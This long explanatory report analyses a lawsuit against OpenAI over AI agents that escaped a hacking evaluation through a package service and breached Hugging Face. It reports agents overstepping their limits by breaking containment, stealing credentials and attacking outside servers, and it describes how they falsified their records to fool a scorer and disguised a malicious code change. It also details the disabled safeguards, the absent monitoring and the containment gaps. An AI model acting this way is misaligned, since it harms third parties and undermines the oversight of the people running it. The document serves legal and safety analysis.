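# The allegation that OpenAI intentionally weakened safety guardrails before its agents hacked Hugging Face

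## The Hugging Face breach and the lawsuit that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On September 29, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court over the breach. One of its central allegations is that OpenAI chose to switch off the agents' cyber guardrails, the safeguards meant to keep a model from hacking, and that this decision helped put the company in breach of the state's anti-hacking law. The allegations are unproved, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

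The events are in much less doubt than their legal significance. OpenAI disclosed most of them, first in a statement on July 21 and then in a long technical report on August 26, and LASST drew heavily on that report for its complaint, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI is therefore both the defendant and the main source of information about the breach, including most of the dates and counts. Its account can be checked at some points because Hugging Face ran its own investigation and two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, separately examined the agents' behavior.

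### Agents, sandboxes and ExploitGym

An agent is an AI model set up to operate a computer. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command, and may continue for hours without a person approving each step. Developers test agents on dangerous work in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer from which the agent should not be able to reach anything that matters. The technical barriers around the sandbox are called the containment.

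The agents had no direct access to the internet, but OpenAI deliberately left one opening in their containment. Agents often need to install software to do their work, so OpenAI let them download packages through Artifactory, a service it hosted on its own research network.

The test was ExploitGym. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes 898 tasks built from real security flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 browser engine and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). The model has to turn a flaw into a working attack, sometimes with security defenses switched on, and the test environment checks whether the attack succeeded. OpenAI wanted to know the upper limit of its models' skill at this, so it ran the test without its production classifiers (separate programs that flag or block dangerous requests and outputs) and reduced the models' trained tendency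 to refuse harmful tasks.

Two models took part in the breach. An unreleased model did most of the hacking. In its technical report, OpenAI describes it as an internal research model about the size of its commercial flagship at the time, trained for persistence and for working in groups of agents. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used it. The other model was that flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than paying customers get. OpenAI first called the unreleased model "pre-release", which suggested that it planned to release it to the public. A week later, it added that it had never intended to do so.

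### The breach, July 8 to 21

Agents had already misused Artifactory in May and June, but the events that led to the Hugging Face breach began on July 8. That day, agents reached the public internet through Artifactory and began searching Hugging Face for material related to their test tasks. On July 10, one of them found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It posted them to a message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory, where agents on other test runs could get them.

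The intrusion itself ran from July 11 to July 13. By OpenAI's count, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, which serve its users, and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system, along with private data that included a 731-megabyte file from one user's account. They went from a foothold in a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. LASST says roughly 700 agents were involved, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

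In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to ExploitGym and had broken in to get them, in effect to cheat. This is OpenAI's interpretation of its own logs, and it makes the agents look narrow-minded rather than malicious. Still, much of what they took fits that motive. The 731-megabyte file belonged to CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, and one agent read rows from a protected dataset for evaluating models. The credentials for the messaging system and the private network fit less obviously, though an agent looking for answers might collect any credentials it found. LASST gives the same motive in its complaint, so the two sides seem to agree on it.

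Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI knew about it. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected.

On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that agents in an ExploitGym run were moving through its internal systems. Nobody yet had reason to connect this with the news from Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders made the connection on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stashed in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service while investigating. OpenAI shut down the ExploitGym runs and disclosed the breach publicly on July 21, calling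 it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

In that announcement OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the July 19 alert, but by then the intrusion had been over for six days and Hugging Face had already dealt with it. OpenAI later said it did not know its agents were inside Hugging Face while they were there. That helps OpenAI on whether it knowingly broke in, but helps less on whether it was watching its agents with reasonable care.

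### The suit and its legal route

LASST, a New York nonprofit founded by Tyler Whitmer, filed its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. It is representing itself alongside the law firm Gerstein Harrow. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, cites CNBC's assessment that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems.

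Hugging Face is not a party to the lawsuit, although the servers were its own and Whitmer told WIRED that it is "the obvious potential plaintiff". Whitmer attributed the company's silence to "structural reasons" but did not elaborate in the published quotations. The two companies have been cooperating. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a program that supplies OpenAI's models to security defenders, and in the July 21 announcement Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

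LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), which among other things forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission or causing someone else to access it. Only the owner or lessee of the damaged computers or data can bring a civil claim under CDAFA. Hugging Face is not a party to the case, and LASST was neither owner nor lessee, so LASST sued under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices.

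The UCL prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which makes this route possible for LASST. California's courts read that word to cover any business practice that breaks another law, and a private plaintiff with a loss of its own can sue over it. LASST must still show that OpenAI violated CDAFA, including that it acted knowingly. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges OpenAI's staff or officers caused the access with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is probably true. The UCL also prohibits "unfair" practices, which gives LASST a second basis for suing, because a practice can be unfair even if no other law prohibits it.

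LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 1, 2026. It bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without this law, OpenAI's simplest defense would be that the agents broke into Hugging Face on their own.

LASST is seeking an injunction, which is a court order about future conduct, and its legal fees. It does not ask for damages, which the UCL doesn't offer to any plaintiff. Under the UCL, a private plaintiff can get an injunction or restitution, and only public authorities can collect civil penalties. The UCL doesn't provide for attorneys' fees either, so any fee award would have to rest on another law.

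The main order that LASST requests would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. Taken literally, this would tell OpenAI to obey a law that already binds it. But if OpenAI violated the injunction, it would risk being held in contempt of court, and the court could act without a new lawsuit. Whitmer told Axios that the hope is to push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. It isn't clear that this wording would do so. It doesn't require any particular sandbox or monitoring, and it keeps the word "knowingly", so after another breakout the parties could again argue about what OpenAI knew. LASST also requests a broader ban on unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, but that would leave more to argue about.

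### Whether LASST has standing

LASST must first show standing, meaning that it is entitled to bring the case. The UCL let anyone sue on behalf of the general public until California voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004. A private plaintiff must now have "lost money or property as a result of" the practice it complains about. LASST's claimed loss is staff time. It alleges that its employees "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the breach, and that it has given three such briefings.

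California's highest court has accepted a loss of the same kind, even though it sounds slight. Justice Evans (2023) wrote for a unanimous court in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, in which a physicians' association sued a health insurer that had begun pressuring doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's general counsel estimated that it had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding, including on a guide for its members and a letter asking two state regulators to act. The insurer argued that its policy applied to individual doctors and that the association itself had lost nothing. The court disagreed, reasoning that staff hours spent fighting one practice are lost to the organization's other work, even if employees' salaries stay the same.

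Under the court's conditions, the organization must have been acting on a genuine mission it already had, and the practice must threaten that mission. Money or time spent on the lawsuit, or on preparing for it, does not count.

LASST's loss seems large enough. A few dozen hours is well short of 200, but the court required only some nontrivial amount and accepted an "identifiable trifle". Briefing regulators also resembles the association's letter. On a fundraising page, LASST describes its work as legal advocacy to make science and technology safer, with a focus on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Agents that escape from a test and hack another company clearly fall within that mission, though LASST would have to show that it had this mission before the breach.

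On the same page, LASST says it works "through US courts", which exposes a weakness in its position. When an organization's mission is partly to litigate, it is hard to separate the hours spent on the mission from the hours spent on the lawsuit. The physicians' association learned of the insurer's policy in 2010 and sued in 2012, whereas LASST sued ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement and less than five weeks after the technical report came out. Research for a public briefing in August could easily double as research for a complaint in September, and OpenAI's lawyers will probably ask for the time records.

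This probably won't end the case early. When a defendant challenges a complaint at the outset, a California judge ordinarily assumes the facts alleged in it are true, and on those facts the Aetna decision favors LASST. LASST would face a harder test once it has to produce evidence. Even in Aetna, the court found only that the association had enough evidence for a trial on standing, and sent the case back.

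### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI has said little about the suit in public. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told WIRED that the breach was "a serious incident" and that the company had taken several steps since, then dismissed the case in the words already quoted. He did not indicate whether OpenAI thinks LASST has the facts wrong, the law wrong or no right to sue. Given what OpenAI has published about the breach, it would be easier for the company to contest the law and LASST's standing than to deny the main events.

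News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling, hearing or later filing in LASST v. OpenAI. Routine court papers often go unreported, so OpenAI may have responded formally by now. But there is no sign that a judge has considered whether LASST may sue or whether OpenAI broke the law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit over the same breach in the same court on November 16, according to Boone's (2026) Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

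## What the complaint alleges and what evidence it cites

### The wording of the guardrail allegation

The fullest published version of the guardrail allegation is a paraphrase by Lotz, who covered the complaint for Axios the day it was filed. Lotz reported LASST's argument that OpenAI broke California's data access and fraud statutes through practices including its "decision to disable cyber guardrails for its agents" and to deploy them on "tasks they couldn't solve as intended". The wording is probably Lotz's own, because the article puts other phrases from the complaint in quotation marks but not these.

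Where reporters quote LASST directly, its wording is narrower. In a passage that Bot Mutiny reproduces, LASST writes that OpenAI ran the tests "without the production classifiers intended to prevent models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity". LASST took this phrase from OpenAI, whose August technical report has exactly the same wording. OpenAI's July statement has "used to prevent" instead of "intended to prevent". LASST's sentence covers only classifiers, whereas "cyber guardrails" could also include the models' refusals, which OpenAI reduced for the same test. The press coverage doesn't show whether LASST raises the reduced refusals separately.

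None of the passages that Lotz, Bot Mutiny, Constantin and ABC News quote from the complaint contains the phrase "intentionally weakened". They quote only a small part of the filing, so the phrase could still be in it, but it is more likely a paraphrase. Very similar wording appeared on July 21, two months before LASST sued. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's account, the safeguards "were intentionally reduced for the evaluation". Axios was also paraphrasing. OpenAI's original text, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, describes the models as running "with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

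"Intentionally" is still a fair description of what OpenAI did to the safeguards. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that it runs such tests "with certain safeguards disabled so that the results reflect a model's true capabilities", which means it disabled them deliberately. The word misleads only if it suggests that OpenAI intended the break-in. LASST does allege that people at OpenAI caused the access knowingly or in willful blindness, but that claim needs separate proof.

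The charge about unsolvable tasks is different, because the defect was accidental. OpenAI chose to run ExploitGym, but some of the vulnerabilities in the test turned out not to be exploitable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes this to an unintended fault in the test, since it isn't always easy to tell whether a vulnerability can be exploited. For this half of the charge to be strong, LASST would have to show that OpenAI knew or should have known about the broken tasks when it assigned them.

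Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the suit in stronger terms, as alleging that OpenAI failed to rein in hundreds of rogue agents that it "knew were running amok without proper safeguards". These are again the reporter's words, and the only phrase Law360 puts in quotation marks is that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law". The summary combines two claims with very different support. OpenAI has itself published that safeguards were missing, but whether it knew its agents were out of control depends on how its staff interpreted several earlier warnings.

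Besides unauthorized access, LASST alleges under the anti-hacking law, CDAFA, that OpenAI took or used Hugging Face's data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant", roughly the statute's term for malicious code. *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* (Ordonez and Zahn, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the agents of uploading malicious files. Neither additional allegation depends on whether OpenAI weakened its guardrails. If LASST could prove that OpenAI knowingly caused the unauthorized access, it would have a CDAFA claim even if every classifier had been running.

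The guardrails probably matter more to LASST's claim of unfairness. LASST accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". Lotz connects this accusation to an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organizations to prioritize cyber defense. LASST seems to object that OpenAI is asking everyone else to pay for protection against a danger that OpenAI helps to create.

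### Where the factual claims come from

LASST relied on OpenAI's technical report and the METR report published the same day. The table lists the sources for LASST's main factual claims, and the last column shows how far anyone besides OpenAI has checked each claim.

| Claim in the complaint | Source | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ran the tests without its production classifiers | OpenAI's technical report | METR also reports that classifiers were off, in its entry on GPT-5.6 Sol |
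| Agents reached the internet by May 26 and took control of Artifactory on June 26; tests resumed on July 7 | OpenAI's technical report | METR read one transcript from June; the events in May were outside its scope |
| About 1,200 agents used a hidden message board and about 700 joined the attack | METR | METR's own estimates, from data that OpenAI supplied |
| Agents went from one server process to administrator-level access in under 13 hours | OpenAI's technical report | METR relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for technical details of the intrusion |
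| Agents' reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", and they did not try to notify humans | METR | METR's reading of the agents' transcripts |
| An agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking" | An OpenAI blog post, according to Bot Mutiny | None reported |
| OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems, a library of shared code, and Australian government websites | Disclosures after July, according to Constantin | Outside METR's scope |
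| LASST's staff lost dozens of hours of work | LASST | None reported |

LASST has first-hand knowledge of only the last claim. It uses the attacks on RubyGems and the Australian websites to argue that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again. This matters because a court normally wants some reason to expect a repetition before it issues an injunction.

The two August reports are not fully independent. OpenAI supplied METR's data and used METR's findings in its own analysis. But METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the two accounts differ in places. For example, METR mentions two working Hugging Face credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. Both could be right if only two of the 14 worked when the agent tried them, but OpenAI implies that it tested more than that. LASST doesn't need the exact number, but OpenAI's lawyers could use such differences to question the details,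 even though most of those details come from OpenAI.

### The METR investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between July 29 and August 16. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, once to clear up questions about its data and once to supply a much fuller set of transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

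OpenAI chose the period the investigators would examine, June 26 to July 13, but nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later. They worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

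The investigators' collection is good evidence for counting agents. To test how complete it was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The figure of about 1,200 agents also fits the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found by searching for traces of the board. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain, because some agents may have taken part only briefly. But participation was clearly the norm. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

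METR's explanation of the attack differs from OpenAI's. According to OpenAI, the agents wanted solutions to their test tasks. METR found that many of them already knew how to get the right answers without doing the tasks. They held back because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, and they went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. According to Constantin's summary, LASST says the agents wanted data to help them score better, which fits either account.

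The phrase "out of scope and unethical" is METR's summary of the agents' reasoning, whereas LASST says an agent itself wrote "clearly infrastructure hacking". Both phrases are evidence about the agents, and LASST would still have to connect them to what people at OpenAI knew. METR also reports that the agents were instructed to attack their assigned target only through one specified flaw, which helps OpenAI because the agents were disregarding their instructions.

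Ordonez and Zahn, citing METR and Redwood Research, write that the agents tried to cover their tracks. According to the METR report, agents extensively researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, but in the reasoning that the investigators read, the aim was always to fool the automated scorer and never a human reviewer. In at least one deception of another kind, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-looking description.

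The falsified records also affect how much a court could trust the transcripts. METR found clear evidence of them in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators found no large-scale falsification, but they acknowledge that they might have missed a more skillful attempt.

A bigger weakness is that the investigators did not read most of the material themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, it described the malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. The investigators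 noticed no case of the model misleading them on purpose, but they could not rule it out. I would trust the broad findings more than any single anecdote, because they rest on counts and on many transcripts.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut some context about how it had trained and used the internal research model. METR states that, apart from the cuts it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that it made some drafting choices partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, though it stands by its findings.

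The main limitation of METR's report for assessing the guardrail allegation is its scope. METR and OpenAI agreed on a scope that excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and how well OpenAI investigated it. The report is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff decided, though it is strong evidence of what the agents did.

### What the evidence is worth in court

A complaint doesn't prove its allegations, but this one is stronger than most at this early stage because much of it repeats OpenAI's own statements. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true, but California's Evidence Code makes an exception when a party's own statement is used against it. LASST could therefore offer the technical report as proof that OpenAI ran the tests without classifiers, and OpenAI would have trouble getting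 it excluded.

The exception doesn't cover statements that OpenAI offers in its own favor. To prove that it didn't know its agents were inside Hugging Face, OpenAI couldn't simply submit its own report and would probably need a witness. But once one party has used part of a document, California lets the other introduce the rest of what it says on the same subject. If LASST quotes OpenAI on the missing classifiers, OpenAI can add its reason for leaving them off.

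OpenAI could also dispute or qualify its earlier statements, which are evidence but do not bind it. That would be awkward for the claims about the classifiers, because its July statement and August report agree on them. The parts of OpenAI's account that make it look careless are fairly credible, since it had little reason to exaggerate them. Its statements about what staff failed to notice or understand deserve more caution, because they help its defense and nobody outside the company has tested them.

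LASST will surely want to use OpenAI's concession that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", which OpenAI qualified with the words "with the benefit of hindsight". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the concession on the day the report was published. The new precautions that OpenAI describes in the same report would be harder to use, because California bars evidence of precautions taken after an event as proof of negligence or other culpable conduct. The rule exists partly so that defendants aren't punished for fixing things.

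METR is not a defendant, so its report doesn't qualify for the same exception. LASST might need testimony from one of the investigators, or the transcripts themselves. The agents' reasoning in those transcripts reads like testimony, but no person wrote it. In a 2014 case about red-light cameras, the California Supreme Court held that automatically generated data isn't hearsay because only a person can make a "statement" under the Evidence Code. Whether that holding would extend to an AI model's account of its own thinking is much less certain. Even if it did, LASST would have to show that the records were authentic, and OpenAI could use the falsified entries to dispute that.

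### What is missing, and what discovery could add

The published evidence doesn't show who at OpenAI decided to run the tests this way or what they considered. The published quotations from the complaint include no internal messages, approvals or employee testimony. OpenAI used the phrase "with certain safeguards disabled" without identifying who disabled them. METR reports that OpenAI approved restarting experiments on July 7 but doesn't name who approved it.

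OpenAI may have been following a standing practice rather than making the kind of "decision" that LASST alleges. It writes that its research often runs without the safeguards it uses for customers, and that it runs cyber tests without blocking classifiers for both internal and public models. If this was standing practice, perhaps nobody asked in July whether it was wise to run these particular models that way, given what agents had already done to Artifactory. That would make it harder for LASST to show that someone knowingly accepted the risk of a break-in, though it would not make OpenAI look careful.

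LASST could try to find out through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. The most useful documents would be the written approvals for the July tests, any risk assessment that came with them, and the messages staff exchanged after the earlier Artifactory incidents. LASST could also require OpenAI to name a witness to testify about how it configures such tests. In California, LASST can start discovery before the judge rules on whether its complaint is legally sound, though OpenAI could ask the judge to postpone discovery.

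It could also seek METR's private report, which includes the excerpts that OpenAI kept out of the public version. The internal research model still exists. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so an expert could in principle test how it behaves with the classifiers on. OpenAI would fight such a request, and a judge might well refuse it.

OpenAI's account of its response to the breach suggests that it may also resist disclosure by claiming legal privilege over some of the work. It says that outside lawyers took part and that some of its technical experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were "retained to assist counsel". American courts have ruled both ways on similar claims in data-breach cases, often depending on whether the company would have commissioned the same investigation anyway for business reasons. Privilege wouldn't protect the underlying facts,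 or ordinary messages that engineers sent each other before the breach. OpenAI could also ask the judge to keep trade secrets confidential, so LASST might learn who approved the tests long before the public does.

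## Which safeguards were off, and which were meant to hold

"Guardrails" can mean protections built into the model, protections between the model and its user, or containment, which limits what the model's computer can reach. For the July test, OpenAI ran its models without most of the protections on their behavior and relied on containment to keep the agents out of other people's systems. Whether "weakened" is accurate therefore depends on the safeguard and the model. It may be accurate for GPT-5.6 Sol but is doubtful for the internal research model.

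The table shows the position during the July ExploitGym runs, as far as OpenAI and METR have published it.

| Safeguard | What it does | Internal research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Separate programs flag or block dangerous requests and outputs | Off | Off, though on for customers |
| Trained refusals | The model itself declines harmful tasks | Reduced | Reduced |
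| Production system prompts | Standing instructions tell the model to stay within bounds | Absent | Absent |
| Auto-review | A second model checks risky actions before they run | Absent | Absent |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions | Software follows the agent's work and can raise an alarm | Not running | Not running |
| Security monitoring of the research network | Software looks for signs of intrusion in OpenAI's own systems | On | On |
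| Containment | Technical barriers keep agents off the internet and away from other systems | On, but failed | On, but failed |

### What each safeguard does

A classifier checks what a user sends to the model or what the model produces, usually with little information about the user's purpose. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of giving the attack logs to commercial AI models while investigating the breach. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". METR had similar trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI let it use the model without cyber classifiers. OpenAI can evidently remove the classifiers for one user without changing the model.

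Refusals come from a model's training, so there is no separate program to switch off. OpenAI has not explained how it reduced them for the test. It could have trained the models further, given them different instructions, or used versions that had received less safety training. The agents probably kept some restraint, because METR understood that neither model was "helpful-only", a term for models trained to help with any request. OpenAI did have a less restrained, "rail-free" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it later lent METR for some of the analysis, but METR doesn't indicate whether any agent in the breach ran on it.

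A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before its task. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. OpenAI gives research models a lighter, more generic prompt in tests. The task instructions limited the model to one specified flaw, but this was more a scoring rule than a safety rule, since it came with a warning that any other approach would fail.

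In Auto-review, another Codex feature, a second model examines any action that needs special permission before the agent takes it, and either blocks the action or asks the user. OpenAI recommends this mode to customers, so its absence from a test is less striking than the absence of the classifiers. Asking the user would also have been impractical in July. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and many ran for days.

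The table lists monitoring twice because OpenAI had one kind running and not the other. Its security tool, which produced the July 19 alert, watched for suspicious network and account activity, but such tools don't track what an agent is trying to do. OpenAI has separate software that checks an agent's chain of thought and actions for signs of deception or attempts to get around a restriction. In its August report, OpenAI writes that it had concentrated this software on the coding agents its staff use, "rather than research workloads". It also makes clear that the software's current version was not running during the breach.

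### What OpenAI admitted, and when

In its July 21 statement, OpenAI admitted that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" and that it ran the test without production classifiers. Near the end, OpenAI adds that "these deployment safeguards were intentionally not enabled" because the test was aimed at cyber vulnerabilities. "These" most naturally means the safeguards in a blog post from the same week, which the previous sentence refers to. The wording has caused some confusion because it sounds as if it covers every protection that customers get.

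The post, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes what OpenAI did after a model built for very long tasks got around its restrictions during limited internal use. OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on those failures, trained the model to keep following instructions over long sessions, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The post doesn't discuss cyber classifiers. The admission probably refers mainly to the monitor, because developers don't "enable" an evaluation or a course of training for a particular test.

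OpenAI may have worded this loosely. Its reason, that the test was about cyber vulnerabilities, applies better to classifiers than to a monitor. Perhaps whoever drafted the sentence was thinking of all the customer safeguards. Either way, OpenAI admits the choice was deliberate.

The narrower reading is in one respect worse for OpenAI, because the monitor was already in use inside the company. According to the OpenAI post, staff regained access to the long-task model, with the new safeguards in place, "several weeks" before July 20. That timing is too vague to prove that the monitor was ready when testing resumed on July 7, but it probably was. It might still have needed work before it could handle tens of thousands of agents whose assigned task was hacking.

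In an update on July 28, OpenAI added that the test environment gave the models no direct internet access, and that they got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. In effect, OpenAI was saying that it had meant this containment to work.

In the August 26 technical report, OpenAI repeats that it ran the test without production classifiers and adds that the models lacked its deployed system prompts and auto-review systems. It says separately that GPT-5.6 Sol ran "without classifiers and with reduced safeguards". That wording suggests that the missing classifiers and the reduced refusals were separate changes, though OpenAI does not mention refusals by name in that passage.

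Some outside accounts went further than these admissions. A week after the disclosure, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) described a testing environment where researchers "purposefully turned off safety guardrails", without specifying which ones. Willison wrote that OpenAI had "removed safety filters" from an unfinished model, and that without guardrails there was "nothing to prevent" it from trying to break out of the sandbox. He was right that little in the setup would discourage an attempt, but the sandbox, which he also describes, was the safeguard meant to make an attempt fail. "Removed" may also be the wrong word, because the model had perhaps never had those filters.

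### Why OpenAI tested without filters

OpenAI wanted to use ExploitGym to measure the upper limit of its models' hacking skill, and a blocking classifier would stop the behavior the test measures. OpenAI reports that its production systems would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe. With those systems on, models with strong and weak hacking skills might both have scored close to zero.

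The ExploitGym paper, which Willison quotes, reports that GPT-5.4 solved 54 of the 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. A developer would want to know about an increase that large between two versions of its model, and a good enough filter on both would have hidden it.

Refusals distort the score in much the same way, because a model that declines a task scores zero, like a model that tries and fails. Even a model that attempts the task can score below its ability if it gives up too soon. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Claude Opus 4.6 and often stopped early after deciding that its target couldn't be exploited.

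The usual reason for testing a model without the filters its customers will have is that filters fail. Users find ways around them, and a thief who copied the model could run it without the classifiers. The developer therefore needs to know how much damage the model could do when a filter misses something, because a more capable model needs stronger protection. OpenAI gives the practical part of this argument when it writes that it measures underlying capabilities so that it can "design appropriate safeguards".

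Under this reasoning, safety depends almost entirely on containment. If nothing is supposed to stop the model from hacking, containment has to restrict it to its assigned target. OpenAI accepts this in its August report, writing that research without production safeguards requires "strong sandboxing and isolation mechanisms". For the same measurement, it also let some agents do far more reasoning than its commercial products allow, which gave them more time to look for a way out.

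The argument is sound for switching off classifiers and reducing refusals, but much weaker for going without monitoring. Software that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't change what the agent can do, so it needn't change the score. Permitted hacking is hard to tell from forbidden hacking, since every ExploitGym agent is attacking something, but an agent that has turned from its assigned program to OpenAI's own package service is fairly easy to recognize. OpenAI now plans to monitor chains of thought across its evaluations of frontier models, so it evidently thinks monitoring and measurement are compatible.

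System prompts fall somewhere in between. A strong instruction to avoid harmful actions could make a model hold back on the task and lower its score. An instruction to attack the assigned target freely but leave every other system alone should reduce the score much less, although it might not have been enough to stop these agents. OpenAI has published some experiments on whether the missing safeguards would have prevented the breach.

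OpenAI introduces ExploitGym as an example of the evaluations it conducts "before releasing a model to the public", but that description doesn't fit either model well. GPT-5.6 Sol was already OpenAI's commercial flagship, and OpenAI never intended to release the internal research model. It could plausibly have tested the released model as a baseline and the research model for an early look at what later products may be able to do. The research model might also have contributed to those products, for instance by generating training data, but METR notes that this was outside the scope of its investigation. OpenAI doesn't explain what decision depended on the July results.

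### How OpenAI built the containment

OpenAI gave each agent its own isolated working environment and controlled the network connection separately. The network rules varied by type of research. OpenAI says some runs had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a centrally controlled service. In the ExploitGym runs, the only intended network access was for software packages.

That opening was consistent with the benchmark's own rules. According to the passage of the ExploitGym paper that Willison quotes, they permit routine package installation and the download of tools needed to build V8, and block all other outside connections. OpenAI's arrangement was stricter in principle, because Artifactory ran inside its network and agents never had to contact a public package server directly. But Artifactory itself needed internet access to fetch packages, so the barrier depended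 on Artifactory rejecting every other request.

On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet after gaining control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent then got out through Artifactory. OpenAI concludes that a ban on direct internet access "proved insufficient" when agents could reach shared services that were connected to the outside.

The barrier between agents was weaker still. METR writes that OpenAI meant the agents to be fully isolated from each other, yet they all used the same Artifactory service, which isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity apart. Agents could post on their main message board with only the minimal permissions they needed to install packages, so OpenAI had effectively not built isolation between agents on this service.

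OpenAI says its controls "balanced security and utility" based on how it understood the threat at the time. This is the closest it has come in anything it has published to admitting that it chose looser containment than it could have had. But the statement describes the design of the research environment in general, not a decision to relax the rules for ExploitGym.

### Removed, never added, or failed

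OpenAI could have "weakened" its safeguards by removing a protection from a released model, by never giving one to a research model, or by loosening the containment. These are different kinds of conduct, and the evidence for each is different.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of OpenAI removing safeguards. Customers get this model with classifiers, but OpenAI ran it in the test without them and with reduced refusals. METR describes the cyber classifiers as "intentionally off". "Weakened" is a fair word for the test configuration, but not for the version customers were using.

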